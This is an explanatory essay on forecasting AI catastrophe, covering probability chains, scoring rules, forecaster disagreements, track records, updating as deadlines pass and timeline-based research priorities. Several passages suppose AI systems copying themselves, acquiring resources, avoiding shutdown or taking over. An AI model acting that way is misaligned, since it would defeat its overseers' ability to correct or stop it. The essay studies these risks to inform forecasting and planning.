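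Combining forecasts from different groups of people can produce an implausible result. In autumn 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and its median gap between that and superintelligence was 28 months. Together these put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first fully general AI. Few forecasters can believe that superintelligence will come before fully general AI. About 1,800 people answered the question about weakly general AI, but only 357 answered the one about the gap.

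The site's users think human extinction soon after AGI is unlikely. In *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), they put the chance at 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later. In October 2025 they also gave a median date of February 2046 for the last human death if AI causes extinction before 2300, but only about a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

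### Can a long chain be trusted?

Critics say that multiplying many probabilities produces answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chance at about 50% for each stage, and so under 2% for all six. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of winning was 25% by the same reasoning but 74% on prediction markets.

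People make this error partly because they don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of two safeguards has a 20% chance of failing if it is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. Each safeguard then has a 40% chance of failing overall, and multiplying 40% by 40% gives a 16% chance that both fail. But if the first fails, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance that the second fails rises to 50%. The correct chance that both fail is therefore 40% × 50%, or 20%. With six such safeguards, multiplying the 40% chances gives a 0.4% chance that all fail, while the correct figure is 2.3%.

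People are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get more than 11% from a ten-step argument, however strong it is. A multi-step argument also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, questioned whether this was a fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account, and some outcomes require many things to happen. Carlsmith adds that guessing the overall probability directly can hide those requirements. As a check, he shortened the argument to three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

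A vivid story tends to cause the opposite error, making people overestimate its probability. If each of six events has an 80% chance of following from the one before, each step seems likely, but the whole story has only a 26% chance of happening. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own scenario, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report and put the risk above 77%, argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival requires ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving. If catastrophe instead requires ten things to go wrong and each has an 80% chance, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving. For anyone who habitually fills in cautious numbers, the result depends on which list they use, so forecasters should try both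 and explain any gap between the results.

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave medians for the six premises that multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. This fits the critics' view that multiplying the premises gives too low a probability, but it doesn't prove it, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of each person's product. It also doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

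## Can these forecasts be tested before the deadline?

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day, and after a few hundred of these forecasts anyone can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2100 makes one forecast about one event, and probably won't live until it can be checked. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test these forecasts sooner, or at least to test the forecasters.

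### What a scoring rule can and can't reward

Researchers grade probabilities with proper scoring rules, formulas that give a forecaster the best expected score for stating what she really believes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two of them. If f is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, then

Brier score = 2(1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

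Logarithmic score = ln f, from 0 (best) to −∞ (worst)

| Probability given to a catastrophe | Brier, if none happens | Brier, if one happens | Log, if none happens | Log, if one happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 1.805 | −0.05 | −3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.996 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 2.000 | almost 0 | −13.8 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0 | −∞ |

As long as no catastrophe happens, the forecasters' scores are almost the same. If one happens, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million get almost the same Brier score but clearly different logarithmic scores, which is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the logarithmic rule for very small risks.

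Neither rule works for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them. A forecaster who is scored only if people survive gets the best score by saying 0%, whatever she believes.

Some scholars want to penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock object that this would mix advocacy with accuracy and damage forecasters' credibility. They would ask forecasters for honest probabilities and let policymakers account for the greater danger of an underestimate.

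### Predicting other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its later dates, organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Organisers can learn that median within days, without waiting for the real outcome. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully, her best guess at their median should be her best guess at the truth.

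Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can go wrong. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if they know that one of them always researches the question carefully, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, only that number can win.

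Another difficulty is that a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. Large teams help less with secrets. An employee who knew that her company had built a dangerous AI model would score better by forecasting as if she didn't know.

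Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for being close to the real outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The first two groups had nearly identical median errors and were clearly more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes.

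These conditions suited the method because the participants and the panel could look up the same recent figures. No such figures exist for extinction by 2100. Two groups could predict each other's forecasts perfectly and both be wrong, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Another approach uses events due within a few years that should change people's forecasts of a later catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rate questions about such events with an "evidence ratio". They take the average probabilities that forecasters would give to a catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't, then divide the difference by the typical spread of opinion in the two cases. Suppose a panel would give an average probability of 12% if AI passed some test by 2030 and 4% if it failed,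 with a standard deviation of four percentage points in both cases. The ratio is 8/4, or 2. It is about zero for an irrelevant question, such as whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. A high ratio means that forecasters agree the event matters, though they could all be mistaken.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues had their 22 worried and sceptical forecasters search for questions of this kind. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

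The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their forecasts for 2100. The project produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four for participants to consider for about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

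The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

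A much larger figure would have been odd because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if the answer to one question could be expected to bring two people much closer, they would probably disagree less already. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is an even chance that a test will show AI resisting shutdown. If it does, they move to 30% and 1.8%. If it doesn't, they move to 10% and 0.2%. The gap becomes either 28.2 or 9.8 points, which averages to 19, the same as today. The average gap can shrink only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

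Both sides can still learn a lot from a question without moving closer to agreement. The worried group learned most from questions about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, while the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from economic growth or most measures of AI capability.

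The two groups also disagreed about timing, which no question that resolves by 2030 can settle. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) that one of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population, would happen within the next thousand years.

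The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that worried people need such arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another reader agreed, but added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong warning sign.

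### Track records on nearer questions

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against them. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

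| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on climate, as we would expect if they simply thought all technology would advance faster.

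Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. This rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and it would likewise be right about human extinction in every year before extinction happened.

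Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
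| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests, but revenue was nearly double what they expected. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey may explain part of that error. However, Epoch AI notes that many respondents seem to have assumed revenue would at most triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

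A question more closely related to catastrophe asked whether OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Forecasters gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this was only a mild miss, but many respondents had specifically doubted that models could give useful help to non-experts. Over the whole survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later.

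### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own story, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that, overall, events in 2025 moved at 65% of the story's pace. At that pace, a year of the story takes about 18 months.

That figure depends on several choices. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project averaged within each category first. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. In the story, AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than predicted.

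By August 2026 the project put the pace at roughly 70–90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't prove that progress sped up. At a pace of 75%, AI companies would fully automate coding in mid-2027. The project also recorded a clear miss, since the story has China's government merging the efforts of the country's AI companies in mid-2026 and there was little sign of this.

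This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, even considering that its authors graded it themselves. But it covers only the early part of the scenario. Even if revenue and test scores matched the scenario closely for two years, that would be little evidence about whether superintelligent AI would turn on people.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating catastrophe?

Test scores and medals are mainly evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive, not about how risky it will be once it does. A higher chance of arrival can still matter a lot, since raising the superforecasters' chance of AGI from 13% to 40% in the previous section roughly tripled the implied risk of extinction.

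The same correction barely changes the forecast of someone who already expected the technology. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave very capable AI a 90% chance by 2100. Raising that to 100%, and changing nothing else, would move their 0.12% forecast to about 0.13%. Their forecast is low because of what they believe would happen afterwards, for example that killing every human would remain difficult, and a score in a mathematics contest can't refute those beliefs.

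AI might also be more dangerous if AGI arrives early, as both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel expected. So the recent surprises are a reason to raise many forecasts of catastrophe, particularly those that were low because AGI seemed far away, though how much to raise them depends on untested judgements.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risks they gave for 2100. But the questions included some on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who forecast AI well tend to hold any particular view of its dangers.

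The time spans also differ greatly. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years, and that the average question in one well-known comparison of superforecasters was open for 214 days. Experts have beaten simple base rates on some slow-moving political questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than they were over two years.

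More tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### When a deadline passes

Every year without a catastrophe is a small test in itself. If a forecaster learns only that no catastrophe has happened by date s, her probability for a later date t becomes

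F(t | none by s) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

The imaginary forecaster from the first section gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, 10% by 2040 and 25% at any time. If 2030 ends without one, her 10% falls to 8/98, or 8.2%, and her 25% falls to 23/98, or 23.5%. In practice she will also have learned other things about AI over those four years, and these could easily change her forecasts more.

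When a deadline passes without a catastrophe, that also changes how much to trust one forecaster over another. A listener should multiply the odds that one is right rather than the other by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to no catastrophe. Suppose Gita gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance by the end of 2027, Hugo gives it 0.1%, and the listener thinks each equally likely to have the right view of the danger. If nothing happens by then, the listener multiplies the odds on Gita by 0.5/0.999, which nearly halves them. Gita's view now has about a one-in-three chance of being right.

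If Gita had said 5%, the multiplier would be 0.95/0.999, or 0.951. She would lose only about a twentieth of her relative odds, and the listener's trust in her would fall from 50% to 48.7%. Claiming in January 2028 that events had refuted her would be a serious overstatement, since she had given a 95% chance that nothing would happen. If the decade passed safely, Evan Hubinger's forecast of just over 10% within a decade would lose about a tenth of its relative odds against a view like Hugo's.

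However, a forecaster who keeps renewing a bold deadline loses credibility each time it passes. If Gita gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, and repeats that forecast whenever three years pass without one, the odds in favor of her view halve each time. After four rounds, they are about a sixteenth of what they were.

When the risk is small, learning this way takes far too long. Each year without a catastrophe favours a hazard rate of 0.1% a year over one of 1% by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take roughly 330 such years for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

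### Can survivors learn from surviving?

There is an objection to this in the case of extinction. People can only observe that humanity has survived, because otherwise they wouldn't be there to observe anything. They would see survival whatever the risk was, so it may seem that they can't learn from it whether Gita or Hugo was right.

A medical example shows why it can. A hospital has two anaesthetics, one that kills half of patients and one that kills one in 1,000. It gives each drug to 1,000 patients, who don't know which they got, and those who die never wake up. 500 patients wake from the dangerous drug and 999 from the safe one. Waking is the only outcome a patient could observe, but about two-thirds of those who wake received the safe drug, so a patient who wakes is right to conclude that hers was probably the safe one. The listener's odds on Gita and Hugo are the same, for the same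 reason. Everyone involved was alive when Gita and Hugo made their forecasts, and might or might not have survived to 2028.

Humanity's long past is harder to use as evidence about risk, because anyone who looks back must find that humanity has survived so far. Philosophers disagree about how strongly this record shows that past risks were low. The problem is much smaller for a catastrophe that kills, say, 15% of humanity, since most people would live to see that the forecast had come true.

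Survival distorts the track records of people who forecast extinction. Suppose a hundred forecasters each gave a 10% chance of extinction by some date, and 10% was the true probability. In every future where someone survives to compile their results, all hundred will have warned of an extinction that didn't happen. The compiler should lower their relative odds by a tenth only once, not once per forecaster, because they all forecast the same event.

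## How should uncertain dates affect what people work on now?

People choose careers, research topics and grants long before anyone can tell which forecaster was right. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that planning only for the median year for advanced AI is a mistake, even for someone who trusts the forecast. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell in the next US presidential term, but he gave only a 35% chance that AGI would arrive during that term. Someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared if AGI came sooner, and would miss chances to use the extra time if it came later.

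Ord's own forecast is for "transformative AI", loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is three to 100 years away. He uses this milestone because most plans need to produce results before it.

Ord worries that government ministers who hear such a range of dates will pick whichever one suits them, since the experts haven't ruled it out, or will wait until the experts agree. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares them to the leaders of a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and earthworks to divert the lava, which take longer to build, in case it erupts later.

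### Adding up the dates

The value of a plan is a sum over all the periods in which its deadline might fall:

V = Σ p(i) × g(i) × r(i)

- p(i) is the probability that the critical time, when the work has to be in use, falls in period i.
- g(i) is the good the work can do if the critical time falls then.
- r(i) is the chance that the work is ready by then.

The table compares three plans that cost the same, using an invented forecast with a median of 2037. The middle columns show g × r, the good each plan does after allowing for the chance that it isn't ready.

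| Plan | Before 2030 (25% likely) | 2030–2039 (35%) | 2040 or later (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Built for 2037 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

The plan built for the median year is the best of the three if AI arrives in the 2030s, but it has the lowest expected value.

The same formula shows how much more an hour of work has to achieve in the early case to make up for a low probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives early and a 75% chance that it arrives late, and that all work is ready in time. An hour aimed at the late case does one unit of good if AI arrives late and none otherwise, so its expected value is 0.75 units. If an hour aimed at the early case does m units of good when AI arrives early and none otherwise, its expected value is 0.25 × m, which is higher only if m is more than 3.

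That threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions. If the early work has only a 60% chance of being ready in time, m has to be more than 5. If it is certain to be ready and also does half a unit of good when AI comes late, its value is 0.25 × m + 0.375, and m only has to be more than 1.5. So whether early work is still useful if AI comes late can matter as much as the dates.

### Projects that take years

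Ord applies this reasoning to writing another book, which he used to think he no longer had time for. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including a year or more after publication, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. If it arrives by then, the book does no good. Otherwise the book does all the good he hoped for, so the risk reduces its expected value to about 80% of what it would otherwise be.

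This assumes that a book would do the same amount of good whenever AI arrived. If a book ready for an early arrival would do three times as much good as one ready for a late arrival, the lost fifth accounts for 0.6 of a possible 1.4 units of good, and the book keeps only 57% of its value. Someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would also discount the book's value more than Ord does.

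But even after a 50% loss, a project can still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative, Ord told Wiblin. He mentions Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He also mentions the field of AI governance, which hardly existed when he met one of its founders ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners.

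These successes were picked in hindsight, and a fair estimate must also include the organisations and research fields that failed. Ord's general rule is more modest. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best option about half the time once she accounts for the chance that AI arrives first. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. A person whose five-year project becomes obsolete in its fourth year will feel foolish, but she may still have made the right choice given what she knew.

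Later dates also change which work is useful. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today's. If it arrives in 2035, a financial crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and China may make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan. High unemployment caused by AI may have made voters eager to slow it down. Work that depends on knowing particular people at particular companies would have lost much of its value by then. A European rival to American AI projects would be pointless if transformative AI arrived in two years but could be very important if it took ten.

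Ord concludes that people who take later dates seriously should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's governments and companies, and more open to ideas that look politically impossible now. His example is the Cold War bombers that the superpowers had agreed to scrap. Each side sawed its bombers in half and left the pieces where the other's spy planes could see them, a solution people found only after years of thinking about how to verify disarmament.

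### The case for concentrating on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who estimated the deaths from an AI takeover, agreed in the comments on Ord's essay that forecasts should be broad, but he thinks most people should still focus on early dates. He gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it does so within five.

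Greenblatt's main reason is leverage, meaning how much good a given amount of effort does if AI arrives in a given period (g × r in the formula). Few people are working on the problem now, so each one makes more difference. Safeguards are also easier to design for a world that closely resembles the present one, and people tend to think more clearly about what is concrete and near. He also expects AI to be more dangerous if it comes early, so good work can usually remove more risk. He expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late dates would be if AI comes early.

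The strength of this argument depends on the dates. Greenblatt's 50% makes the two cases equally likely, so early work is the better choice if it has any advantage in leverage. With Ord's one-in-five chance, an hour has to count more than four times as much in the early case, or more than twice as much if half of its value carries over. The two forecasts are for different milestones, and Ord's is probably harder to reach. Greenblatt adds that he usually states probabilities close to his own judgement, before adjusting for other experts' views, so that people don't end up copying one another. The adjustment would make his median somewhat later.

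The claim about carrying over is the easiest to doubt. One reader pointed out that AI companies also reason from early dates. They say that powerful AI may come soon and that they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then they advance the technology. If powerful AI was decades away, that work may have made things worse.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that leverage depends on more than how much risk a person can remove. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two researchers estimated how good that future would be if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a handful of people seizing nearly all power. One put the value 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other put it 54% higher. Both gave 2045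 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they thought China would be more likely to lead.

By these estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These ratios don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027 would need to lower the risk in the 2027 case by 3.9 to 4.6 points to do as much good.

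The exact ratios deserve little trust. The researchers describe some of their inputs as guesses and say that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their more durable point is that the best date to aim at depends on the kind of work:

- **Preventing takeover, for people who can start now.** Forethought thinks they should lean towards early dates, because skilled people would be the scarcest resource if AI came soon.
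- **Preventing takeover, for funders.** They should aim closer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Later on, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.
- **Making the future better if there is no takeover.** This work should lean towards later dates such as 2045.

The advice for the last group follows from the same assumption that Greenblatt uses to argue for focusing on early dates, which is that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. Preventing takeover then removes more risk in the early case, but efforts to improve the future are wasted if a takeover happens anyway. If the chance of takeover is 40% in the early case and 20% in the late case, the same improvement has a 60% chance of mattering in the early case and an 80% chance in the late case, so it is worth a third more in the late case. Greenblatt says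 he has most sympathy for this counterargument, though he doubts that such work should get a large share of the effort.

### One person and a hundred people

The first few people in a field usually pick the best opportunities, so later arrivals add less. If every hour of work were equally useful regardless of how many people were already doing it, the calculations above would imply that everyone should focus on the same period.

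Let 100 people divide themselves between early and late cases with probabilities of 25% and 75%. The good they do in each case grows with the square root of the number working on it, so four times as many people do twice as much good. Work counts four times as much in the early case, and nothing carries over. The expected value is then

0.25 × 4 × √(number working on early) + 0.75 × √(number working on late)

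| Working on early | Working on late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 36 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 7.5 |

The best split is 64 to 36, so most people should focus on early dates, but it would be a mistake for everyone to do so. At that split, one more person adds the same amount on either side, so she should choose the side where her skills and opportunities are better.

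Ord recommends a similar division of labour. Someone should be preparing for each plausible date, but no one needs to prepare for all of them. A person with a rare chance to rise through a government over ten years should take it, and a person who can get something useful done this year should carry on. A community can put a third of its members on slow projects, but an individual can't divide their effort in the same way because a project such as a PhD can't usefully be done in part.

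An individual needs to know roughly what everyone else is working on, which is hard to find out. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for early AI, but he suspects AI safety professionals may have gone beyond hedging to betting that AI will come soon. If so, they are putting too little into projects that need five years or more, though he admits he can't see the whole portfolio of work. Greenblatt forecasts early dates, but he also thinks funders spend too little on building the community of people who work on these problems.

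In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the field hedges well against early dates. Even if AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, people will face problems such as mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious. Researchers usually respond by writing a research agenda. But some of the problems are philosophical, of a kind that has seen little progress in 300 years, and Dickens doesn't expect them to be solved in ten years. In a comment on Ord's essay, Dickens wrote that almost no research reports on these topics cover what to do if AI comes soon. He would put more effort into delaying AI, preferably by a pause.

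Ord and Dickens could both be right, since people doing technical safety work may give too much weight to early dates while people researching other problems give too much weight to late ones. One reader of Dickens's essay doubted that the research has to come first, because human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that humans could. Another reader, who studies how AI might concentrate wealth, wanted a pause but didn't know how to help bring one about, and could see ways for their research to help. A community may need more people to campaign for a pause, but that doesn't mean this researcher has to be one of them.

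### Priorities of people with earlier and later dates

The 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security offers some evidence of how forecast dates relate to priorities. Respondents gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into various problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

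On takeover by misaligned AI, the average score was −0.14, slightly in favour of fewer resources. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The group as a whole most wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent dictatorship (+0.78). Work on improving the future scored +0.51.

The split fits Forethought's reasoning, but differences in dates may not have caused it. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to estimate higher risks of extinction or disempowerment (the correlation was −0.25), and anyone who thinks takeover is more likely will want more work on it whatever the date. The question was also ambiguous, and a critic suggested that some respondents imagined dividing a fixed budget while others imagined the whole field growing.

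Respondents favoured advocacy and policy when asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. This gives some support to Dickens's complaint about the balance between technical work and efforts to slow AI down, at least among people who attend such events.

### When to wait for more information

One clear advantage of working later is that people will know more about what needs doing. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called the corresponding problem with early work "nearsightedness". A person who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that another mattered more, or that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

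Other work is worth more the sooner it happens. Finding out early that a field is heading in the wrong direction prevents years of wasted effort. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in stages, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until afterwards.

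That advice was based on a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, then about 26 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, only 12 years away. By the essay's reasoning, the balance should have moved a long way towards direct work. Growth is still valuable if AI comes late, though. Forethought says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and nine more years at those rates would make it between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large.

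Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects, only one of which will matter, and she will learn which in two years. If she starts now, she has a 50% chance of picking the right one. If she waits, she will certainly pick the right one, but her work will be worthless if AI arrives first. Waiting is better if the chance of AI arriving within those two years is below 50%. This leaves out the time the project takes, and it assumes that she learns as much by waiting as by starting. In practice, some early research may be the only way to find out which project matters.

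Waiting to learn when AI will arrive is risky, because good evidence may come too late to use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend starting with work that is useful across many dates, such as training people to evaluate AI systems. For plans that make sense only if AI comes soon, or only if it comes late, they recommend deciding in advance what evidence should prompt a rethink. Their examples include AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

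However, Sarma and colleagues advise against tying an automatic response to any such sign. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. They also warn that early dates may leave no time to watch for signs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that because AI might become extremely capable before 2030, the companies building the most advanced AI need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they can put in place if that happens.

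## How do dated risks enter a society's cost-benefit sums?

A government that pays for AI safety has less to spend on hospitals and roads, so it needs a way to compare the benefits of each. Economists usually convert these benefits into money, including a lower chance of dying.

### Pricing a risk of death

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. US government agencies use values of around $10 million when they assess safety rules.

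If a risk with probability p lies t years away, removing it is worth

p × (value of a statistical life) / (1 + d)^t

to each person today, where d is the yearly discount rate. For an immediate risk of 1%, this is 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 of them, so a society could reasonably pay it over many years.

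The table spreads the same 1% risk evenly over three periods:

| Period | Risk per year | Worth paying per year | Share of GDP per person | Value today, discounted at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1% | $10,000 | 11.8% | $90,000 |
| 20 years | 0.05% | $5,000 | 5.9% | $82,000 |
| 75 years | 0.013% | $1,333 | 1.6% | $52,000 |

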